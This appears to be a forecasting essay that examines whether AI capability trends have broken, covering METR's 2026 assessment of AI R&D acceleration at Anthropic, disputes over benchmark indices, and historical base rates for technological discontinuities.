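That result makes it unlikely that training for particular benchmarks explains most of the acceleration. It does not rule out a broader shift in training towards mathematics and programming, which could raise scores on both reported and unreported benchmarks. Such a shift would bring real progress in those fields, but a forecaster who applied the faster pace to all kinds of work would be too optimistic.

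### A gradual acceleration

The pace may also have been rising smoothly, in which case it will keep rising. Recent scores are barely enough to tell such a curve from a bend, because the quadratic curve and the joined lines from the table above, both fitted to data up to 2025, each give about 163 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 that month. By the end of 2028, the curve would be about 15 points above the joined lines, which is a year of progress at the current pace.

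Since reasoning models appeared, the pace has been nearly constant. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. That fits a bend slightly better than a quadratic curve. But the quadratic predicts a difference of only about 2 points a year between those two periods, which ordinary scatter could easily hide.

### Stacked S-curves

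The acceleration may also be temporary. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data are equally compatible with a plateau in the near future. The paper uses S-curves, which rise slowly, climb fastest at an inflection point and then level off. A single S-curve fitted to METR's record time horizons up to November 2025 has its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

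Their second model multiplies two S-curves:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big[1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big]$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, *b* is the ability of the underlying language model and *r* is the contribution of training it to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of the two contributions. The fitted curves have inflection points in November 2024 for the underlying model and June 2026 for reasoning. On this reading, gains from the underlying model began to slow just as reasoning took over, and the combined growth looked continuously exponential. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point. The product then levels off unless another breakthrough starts a new curve.

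When Ge and colleagues measure errors in minutes, the single S-curve fits METR's data more closely than METR's exponential trend, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18. But METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, where errors are relative to the horizon's length. Measuring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the newest models, and an error of 5 minutes is 150 times GPT-2's time horizon. The S-curve also has an extra fitted parameter, and neither curve was tested on new data. Ge and colleagues present their models as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and they accept that exponential growth may continue.

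Later results rule out the single S-curve. That curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. By METR's measurements at the time, the record was 91 minutes in April 2025 and 110 minutes in July, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data, and METR measured its time horizon at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. That estimate was very uncertain, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and even the lower end of METR's interval for it was 5 hours.

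The two-curve model is harder to test because its second inflection point came later. But an S-curve's percentage growth rate has halved by the inflection point, so if the model were right, the doubling time should have lengthened noticeably by the summer of 2026. Instead, the time horizon of a working week reported for recent models fits a doubling time of about four months since February, close to METR's estimate for the years since 2023.

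The ECI, which rises steadily when the time horizon doubles steadily, has not flattened either. Its record rose by 6.3 points between early February and early June 2026, a rate of about 18 points a year, and the score of 174 that Globaia gives for November is well above the June record. These results count against a plateau that began in mid-2026. They do not show that growth can continue without new breakthroughs, because a third S-curve may already have started.

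### Recent breaks

All these tests are weakest for the most recent months, when a change would matter most to a forecaster. The scan in TasteVal needs at least three models on each side of a break. Epoch AI's search for a bend left out the first and last tenths of the dates, so it could not have found one near the end of the series.

The number of later scores limits the tests even without such rules. Epoch AI's 13 records for reasoning models lie a typical distance of 1.2 points from their line. This is less than the scatter implied by Epoch AI's prediction interval, which also allows for error in the scores themselves. Suppose a new record appears every two months and the pace rises by half, from 14 to 21 points a year. The standard error of the new slope then shrinks as follows:

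| Time since the break | New records | Standard error of the new slope |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 5.1 points a year |
| 6 months | 4 | 3.2 points a year |
| 12 months | 7 | 1.4 points a year |

The increase of 7 points a year is only 1.4 standard errors from zero after four months. It passes two standard errors after about six months, and a test that also had to search for the date of the break would take longer. The acceleration that Anthropic has reported since October 2025 has a much shorter record than the one of 2024.

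The ECI's record in 2026 shows how misleading the latest scores can be. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 had been unbeaten for twelve weeks, while Epoch AI's trend line had risen to 165.2, so a forecaster could reasonably have suspected a slowdown. By November the top score was well above the same line, suggesting an acceleration instead.

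## The acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025

A Claude model has November's top score on the ECI, and the case for a recent break depends mainly on its maker, Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. In November, METR concluded from internal data that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The high scores could reflect scatter, a single jump or a lasting change of pace. They could also mean that the industry's 2024 acceleration reached Anthropic late.

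### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, from a mixture of public and internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The company published a chart of AECI scores in the system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks. Earlier Claude models lie close to a straight line on this chart. Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) scores about 153, and Mythos Preview about 161.

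The earlier line rises by about 15.5 points a year, or 2.6 points in two months. A gain of 8 points exceeds that by 5.4 points, which is about four months of progress at the old pace. Whether this is unusual depends on how much models normally scatter around the line. Epoch AI's prediction interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.9 points for one model and about 4.1 points for the difference between two, so an excess of 5.4 points is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is not unusual. But Epoch's record-setting reasoning models lie only about 1.2 points from their own line, and with that scatter the excess would be more than three standard deviations.

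Anthropic estimated the acceleration using two break dates. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, because a 3-point error in one score changes a two-month slope by about 18 points a year. Anthropic called the result a slope change but did not know whether it would continue with later models.

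The first dispute was over whether the jump existed outside Anthropic's own index, the AECI. Naam used a Claude Opus model to convert the Mythos Preview score to Epoch AI's public scale, the ECI, and got a less impressive result. The conversion has at least one visible flaw, since its value for Claude 3 Opus does not match the published score. Marcus also considered Mythos Preview close to the trend on the ECI. A company can train more directly for its internal benchmarks than for other people's, which might exaggerate a jump on the AECI. But that would explain a sudden departure from Anthropic's own trend only if the company had started doing this more than before.

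Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend line. As of April, Mythos Preview could still have been an outlier, or Anthropic could have found an improvement that had not yet reached its other models.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's later estimates were mostly between 1.5 and 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives the figure from the Opus 5.5 system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure from the system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August.

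| Document | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, April | 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the break date |
| Public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Private risk report, August | Slightly below 2, possibly above |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |

The April estimates compare two slopes on the AECI, whatever caused the difference, while the risk report's estimates are of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. If the company had also hired more researchers, the April estimates could rise while the risk report's stayed the same.

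The distinction matters because Anthropic has tied commitments to a threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more closely.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. METR found that the survey of how staff used the models had too few respondents, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked that research might speed up substantially before the stage the company was watching for.

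Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it thought the true value was more likely to be lower than higher, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.

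METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined this part of the August report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". An Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. With a margin of error of even 10%, the true speed-up could be on either side of the threshold, so the public wording conveyed more certainty than the estimate allowed.

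### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the review on 5 November 2026 together with its main study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. The material, which thezvi lists from the published text, included:

- AECI and other benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
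- records of training compute, and of efficiency gains in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and reinforcement learning
- headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and surveys of staff
- about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

Anthropic withheld some items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic itself therefore measured the scores for the most important models in the analysis.

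METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was still about 15.5 points a year, the new rate is about 29. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison of benchmark progress over the past year with progress from October 2023 to October 2025.

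Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This range partly reflects interviews, internal metrics and the team's own judgement, so it is not a confidence interval. Some members of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

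Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where those conclusions depended on redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

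Thezvi infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published scores. That may be true, but METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Anthropic's interests do not settle the question either, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may welcome faster progress, but a factor above 2 would bring its safety commitments into force. METR does not accept payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and computing credits.

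### What the factor of 1.9 leaves out

Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Like the ECI, the AECI estimates task difficulty from the models' results. When METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimated factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

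That sensitivity is a serious weakness. An estimate of 1.1 means that Anthropic made about 13 months of progress in a year, which is hardly an acceleration, while 2.9 means almost three years of progress. As with any scale for general capability, the size of the steps between models depends on the formula. More results from the same benchmarks would narrow the published interval but not remove this uncertainty.

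The estimated acceleration also depends on how models are dated. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the day when most employees could use it, which puts the model on the same timeline as the released ones. Dating old models by public release and new ones by internal use would have exaggerated the acceleration. If Anthropic released models two months after employees got them, for example, this mix of dates would make a gain of 29 points over 14 months look like a gain over 12 months, raising the estimated factor from 1.6 to 1.9.

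METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, lists several other possible sources of error. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below the pace the company could normally have sustained, the acceleration relative to that normal pace would be a factor of about 1.5, not 1.9. The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in other work. On the other hand, the acceleration could be larger than estimated, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

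### Compute, hiring and AI assistance

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept using more compute, but steady growth would only have sustained the earlier pace of progress.

A simple example shows why the finding is surprising. Suppose growing compute produced half of the old 15.5 points a year and everything else produced the other half. If compute still contributes 7.75 points while the total has risen to 29, everything else now contributes about 21 points, or 2.7 times as much as before. METR argues more generally in its summary that a clear acceleration would probably have required a remarkable increase in other inputs, because research gets harder and depends on compute. The finding also weakens an early guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that much of Mythos Preview's gain came from larger or better pretraining.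 Better pretraining could still be part of the explanation, but faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration over the whole year.

METR's best guess is that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance. METR is much less confident in this estimate than in its finding about compute, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

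The share was probably smaller at the start. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview to human research. So the acceleration may now have a different cause from the event that started it.

Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. This is convincing for a single breakthrough, which would normally produce a level shift. It is less convincing for hiring, because new staff keep working after they arrive, and a company that keeps hiring can offset the growing difficulty of research. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR had headcount data, but not all the evidence it used to weigh the explanations is public.

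Anthropic employees have reported large productivity gains from AI, but their reports are weak evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In April, the estimate for Mythos Preview was about 4 times. People voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

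Even if the answers were accurate, progress would not speed up as much as productivity, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Anthropic estimated in April that staff would need to be roughly 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If a given percentage gain in productivity always has the same percentage effect on the pace, 12 times the productivity gives about 1.6 times the pace. METR's 80% share implies almost the same number, since 1.9 divided by 1.2 is about 1.6. But the two results may agree by chance, since another estimate gives a higher number. Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.75 times as fast, and extending his estimate in the same way to a 12-fold gain gives 2.7 times.

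Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of new code is as valuable as a line of old code, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. It also measures output per researcher, which can double without AI models improving twice as fast.

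### One step or a steeper line

Naam accepts that something changed with Mythos Preview but describes it as a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old slope. He is right only if earlier models followed one trend line, Mythos Preview was clearly above it, and later models followed a parallel line.

Anthropic's April chart supports the first two conditions, but the parallel line is harder to establish. Judging only by the released models, thezvi considers the claim of a step at Mythos valid, although he was always sceptical of it. Opus 4.7 also returned to the old line, so the change had not reached every new Claude model.

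The unreleased models are the best test because they extend the record by several months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed their training in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3 and September to October for Model 4. The table below shows how far above the old line a leading model should be if there was a step of 5.4 points in April, or if the pace was 1.9 times the old one from the start of October 2025.

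| Date | One step at Mythos | Steeper line since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0 points | 5 points |
| April 2026 | 5 points | 7 points |
| July 2026 | 5 points | 10 points |
| October 2026 | 5 points | 14 points |

In April, the two readings were 2 points apart, less than the scatter of one model. By October, they were 9 points apart. Brinsa reports that METR thinks the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. Adding these models also raised the estimated factor to 1.9, from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card.

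Thezvi concludes that a one-time jump followed by the old slope can no longer explain the data. METR's wording is more cautious, with good reason, because three models from one company within a few months probably share training methods, and perhaps measurement errors, so they count as fewer than three independent results. The steeper line also fits badly at the beginning, since it puts Opus 4.6 about 5 points above the old trend in February, when the model was still close to that trend.

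Two steps, one at Mythos Preview and another at Model 2 or soon after, would also fit that pattern. Over a single year, two steps can look almost the same as a steeper line. They lead to different forecasts because a steeper line continues without any further event, while steps continue only if Anthropic keeps finding improvements of similar size.

Scatter alone is now the least plausible of these explanations on Anthropic's scale, because a model 14 points above the line would be almost five standard deviations from it, even with the larger estimate of scatter. A stretched scale remains possible. If one of the assumptions that give a factor of 1.1 is right, much of the apparent gap comes from how the index spaces its hardest tasks.

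### Two companies and one industry record

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up, but disputes that the industry accelerated a second time. The blogger argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. If the first acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, in 2024, and the second was Anthropic's, more than a year later, then the frontier has not sped up twice.

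The public record supports this up to the summer of 2026. The best ECI score rose at an almost constant pace from the first reasoning models to Claude Fable 5 in June, and a doubled pace at Anthropic did not visibly change that trend. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's factor also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. This drop would be expected if Anthropic had sped up more than its competitors, but including other models could also change the estimate by changing the difficulty ratings in the index.

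The scores of Anthropic's released models are hard to reconcile with a stronger version of the argument, that Anthropic simply caught up with the change of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the ECI in June 2024. Had Anthropic improved at the industry's old pace of about 8 points a year until October 2025, and at the newer pace of about 15 after that, its best model would have reached about 151 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Anthropic must therefore have improved faster than the old pace before October 2025, faster than the newer pace afterwards, or both.

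The weaker version can be true of the past and still mislead a forecaster. Suppose companies A and B each gain 15 points a year, and B speeds up to 29 when it is 5 points behind. B closes the gap at 14 points a year, so A still sets the record for a little over four months. Then B takes the lead, and the industry's pace, measured by the record, almost doubles from 15 to 29 points a year, although each company sped up at most once.

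Revenue has followed a similar pattern. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share did. Todd asks whether Anthropic can sustain its growth rate once it accounts for most of the total. The same question applies to capability, because advancing quickly may be easier for a company that is catching up than for one that leads.

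Anthropic now holds the top ECI score. Globaia's figure of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November is 11.5 points above the June record. That is a rate of about 27 points a year, similar to the pace METR found inside the company. But the November and June scores come from different editions of the index, and a single record could be ordinary scatter.

### Observations that would separate the readings

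The next two or three leading Claude models should be informative if Anthropic scores them on an unchanged index.

| Reading | Later Claude models | Industry record |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter | Return to the old line | Old pace |
| One step at Mythos | Stay about 5 points above the old line | Old pace after any jump |
| Lasting change at Anthropic | Gap grows by about 14 points a year | Faster once Anthropic leads |
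| Late catch-up | Slow to the industry's pace | Old pace |

By April 2027, a lasting change would put Anthropic's best model about 21 points above the old trend line, while a single step would still leave it about 5 points above. Scatter could not easily obscure a 16-point difference. Distinguishing a lasting change from a series of large steps would take a longer record, with enough releases to show whether progress comes in bursts.

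Independent scores for Models 2, 3 and 4 would test the existing evidence sooner. If these models scored as far above the trend on new private benchmarks as on the AECI, training for particular tests and the choice of benchmarks would be unlikely to explain the gap. A much smaller gap would favour the lower estimates. Testing the models on tasks without clear answers would show whether the faster pace extends to work that computers can't check.

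By Naam's rule of thumb, 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If AECI points are similar in size, the old slope implies a doubling about every four months and the new one about every two. The 3.6-month figure in METR's November update is not a direct test of this because it covers models from several companies. A series for Claude models alone could provide one if it contained enough long tasks.

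OpenAI's results would help determine whether the acceleration is specific to Anthropic or industry-wide. If AI assistance causes most of Anthropic's acceleration, other companies with similar models should speed up too. If they don't, hiring, private methods or some other feature of Anthropic becomes a better explanation.

On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its safety thresholds. A list of each internal model's score and the date employees first used the model would let outsiders test whether a one-time jump or a steeper trend fits the scores better. Headcount and compute figures for the same dates would help them check the 80% share, but those figures are close to the details Anthropic has declined to publish.

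## How often breaks occur

Forecasters who cannot tell whether a trend has just broken must still judge how likely it is to break later. They usually start with a base rate, which is how often breaks have happened in comparable cases. AI has few such cases, so researchers have looked at other technologies.

### Jumps in other technologies

The largest collection comes from AI Impacts. Its researchers asked people on Facebook and Quora for technologies that had advanced abruptly, offered a bounty for examples, and searched Google Images for steep graphs. This produced about ninety suggestions. For some, the researchers looked for historical data on specific measures, such as cotton ginned per worker per day. They have not fully investigated around fifty of the suggestions.

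AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts each jump into years of earlier progress:

$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{progress since the last record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record}$$

Suppose the last record was 600 units, the record had been rising by two units a year, and a machine reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years and moderate if it is between 10 and 100. It calls one robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it.

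AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. Ten events caused large robust discontinuities:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
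- a superconductor discovered in 1987.

Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower, caused moderate, robust breaks. Another 48 events departed from earlier trends, but those trends were too unclear for the departures to mean much.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends, because it looked for technologies that had jumped. The true frequency could still be higher, since the data for some trends cover only part of their history and may miss jumps.

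The same events give very different rates depending on the unit of counting:

| Unit | Frequency of large robust discontinuities |
|---|---|
| One trend, over its recorded history | 32% |
| One year, averaged over trends | 0.1% |
| One new data point | 1.4% |

If AI models set a new record every two months, a rate of 1.4% per data point amounts to about 8% a year, eighty times the yearly figure. Technologies that improve quickly may have more chances to jump in a year, or their progress may come in smaller steps. The data do not show whether the per-data-point rate or the yearly rate applies to AI.

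The size of these jumps also limits their relevance. At the current pace, a century of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be about 1,400 points. The jump that came with the first reasoning models was 4.7 points, or about nine months of earlier progress, so AI Impacts' method would not have counted it as even a moderate discontinuity. The two AI trends that AI Impacts studied, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image-recognition contest, contained no discontinuity of more than ten years of earlier progress. The contest results included AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, but covered only two years before it.

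Slope changes were more common than large robust jumps. By a rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, often alongside a jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, then by 164 miles per hour a year. AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress when it fitted one line to all the records, so a forecaster who relied on the count of jumps would miss this change.

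### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Early nuclear weapons show how much the size of a jump depends on the measure. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful.

AI Impacts' data begin with gunpowder, around the year 800, at about half the power of TNT. Getting from there to just under twice the power of TNT by 1942 took nearly two doublings in 1,140 years, or one every 600 years. The bomb added another 11.2 doublings:

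$$11.2 \times 600 \approx 6{,}700 \text{ years}$$

This rough estimate is close to the figure of about 7,000 years in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. If the trend were a straight line through the same two early points, the bomb would represent more than three million years of progress.

The jump in explosive power per kilogram that came with nuclear weapons, the largest in the history of explosives, does not appear in their cost. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb, equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT, cost about $335 million to build in 2014 dollars. That is $16,800 per ton, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920. The comparison favors TNT, since its price covers only the explosive, but it gives no sign of a sudden gain. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds the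 wartime costs comparable, and estimates that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950, after a few years of rapid improvement.

### A broader sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including aviation, candles and roller coasters. He judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the definite or possible discontinuities big, which gives a base rate of 24% for big discontinuities. He guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' criteria for a large and robust discontinuity, which would lower the rate to 8%.

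For technologies that had a big discontinuity, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. Sempere converted this to about 1% a year, ten times AI Impacts' figure. But the average leaves out the technologies that never had one. If the other 38 technologies each went 150 years without one, there were 11 big discontinuities in about 6,700 technology-years, or less than 0.2% a year. (The 11 exclude printing, whose big discontinuity came before 1750.) Sempere's estimate for a technology not yet known to be discontinuous is also lower, about 0.1% a year for large and robust discontinuities. For AI, he raised the chance of ever having one to 30%, with a 2% chance each year if it does, and acknowledged that this adjustment was a judgement call.

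A researcher at AI Impacts replied that some of Sempere's categories are very broad. Robotics, for example, contains many separate technologies, so at least one will probably jump at some point even if jumps are rare in each. The rate for a single technology should then be substantially lower. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24% of each, though medium ones were more common in the broad group. Each group had few cases, so this is weak evidence against the objection.

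The reply also raised the possibility that AI is itself one of the broad categories. Whether to treat it as one depends on the forecast. A rate for broad fields suits a forecast of whether any AI ability will jump, but extrapolating the ECI requires the rate for a single average of many abilities, where separate jumps partly cancel out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, objected to judging a development by one chosen measure. GPT-3 might have followed the trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and still have been a discontinuity in writing code or in common-sense reasoning. He thought a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. Counting jumps in any of several abilities can raise the rate of breaks. If 20 independent abilities each had a 1% chance of a jump every year, the chance of at least one jump in a given year would be 18%.

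Searching for breaks after the event can overstate how often they occur, because someone who checks enough measures will nearly always find a jump. Forecasters can limit this by naming the important measures in advance. If the forecast is of when the time horizon will reach a working month, only breaks in the time horizon count.

### Whether AI should progress more smoothly

Both collections mostly cover technologies other than AI, so their relevance depends on whether AI is more or less prone to breaks. AI progress may be smoother because it comes from many small improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants sped up training 15-fold with 21 separate innovations, an average speedup of about 14% each. Leading companies can also improve their data and hardware, so they have more sources of progress.

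Even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, combined several ideas, including its central mechanism, attention, which researchers had introduced three years earlier for machine translation. METR's Thomas Kwa reads the historical record of language models' prediction errors as showing a change in slope of less than a factor of two when transformers arrived in 2017, with no jump. A slope change of that size on an index would still be a break large enough to move a forecast by years.

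Predictable scaling is a second argument for continuity. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so a large jump would require a sudden, very large increase in spending, which is hard to hide. Around 2020, when the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million, a secret project costing $1 trillion would have been just under four years ahead of the trend in computing power. That lead would still be below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it would have made most forecasts of the next few years badly wrong.

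Scaling laws, however, describe one method at a time. Extrapolating the speed of horses in 1890 would have revealed little about cars, even if the data were regular. The best technology for a task often comes from a separate line of work that started far behind but improved faster. Few people invest in it while it is behind, so easy improvements remain when funding increases.

The usual argument that a new technology overtakes an old one gradually is convincing when both can do the job from the start, but it fails when the new one has to cross a threshold before it is useful. People built bad cars long before good ones, and the record for the best available transport began to rise faster without a jump. Aeroplanes, by contrast, got steadily faster for years but could not compete for the transatlantic record until they had enough range. The first non-stop flight was then about four times as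 fast as the best liners. Anyone watching rockets could have predicted a similar jump for missiles, because a ballistic missile has to go far faster than a plane to cross the Atlantic at all.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects mostly continuous progress, guesses that about 10% of progress on important algorithmic problems, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. AI Impacts found a similar figure, 16%, for large robust discontinuities in its trends. Both figures imply that most progress is gradual. Breaks can still matter, because a rare jump can be large and the old forecast's error keeps growing after a change of slope.

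AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) might be an exception to the low base rate of breaks. One is that humans are vastly more successful than other hominids despite a small evolutionary distance, which suggests that small changes in a mind can have very large effects. But evolution was not selecting for the ability to build cities or spacecraft, whereas AI companies test their models on useful work throughout development, so they are more likely to notice and exploit partial versions of an ability before the full version arrives.

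### From a count to a hazard rate

To use a count in a forecast, one has to turn it into a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it has not happened yet. Dividing events by years fails when there have been no events, because it gives a rate of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this. After *S* events in *T* trials, such as years, the chance of one in the next trial is

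$$\frac{S+1}{T+2}$$

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely before any data are seen. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, applied the rule to the arrival of AGI. Researchers had tried for 64 years, since a conference at Dartmouth in 1956, without success. The chance for the next year is therefore 1/66, and the chance of success within 16 years, by 2036, is

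$$1 - \frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81} = 1 - \frac{65}{81} \approx 20\%$$

Davidson considers this too high. The rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious projects rarely succeed so fast. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

His alternative, which he calls a semi-informative prior, lets the forecaster choose four inputs: when serious efforts began, what counts as a trial, the chance of success in the first trial, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. If the first-trial chance is 1/*N*, the chance after *n* failures is

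$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

where *v* is the number of imaginary successes. A larger *v* makes the estimate respond more slowly to failure. Laplace's rule is the special case with *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. With Davidson's central value for yearly trials, *N* = 300, the chance for the next year falls from 1/66 to 1/364 and the chance by 2036 from 20% to 4%.

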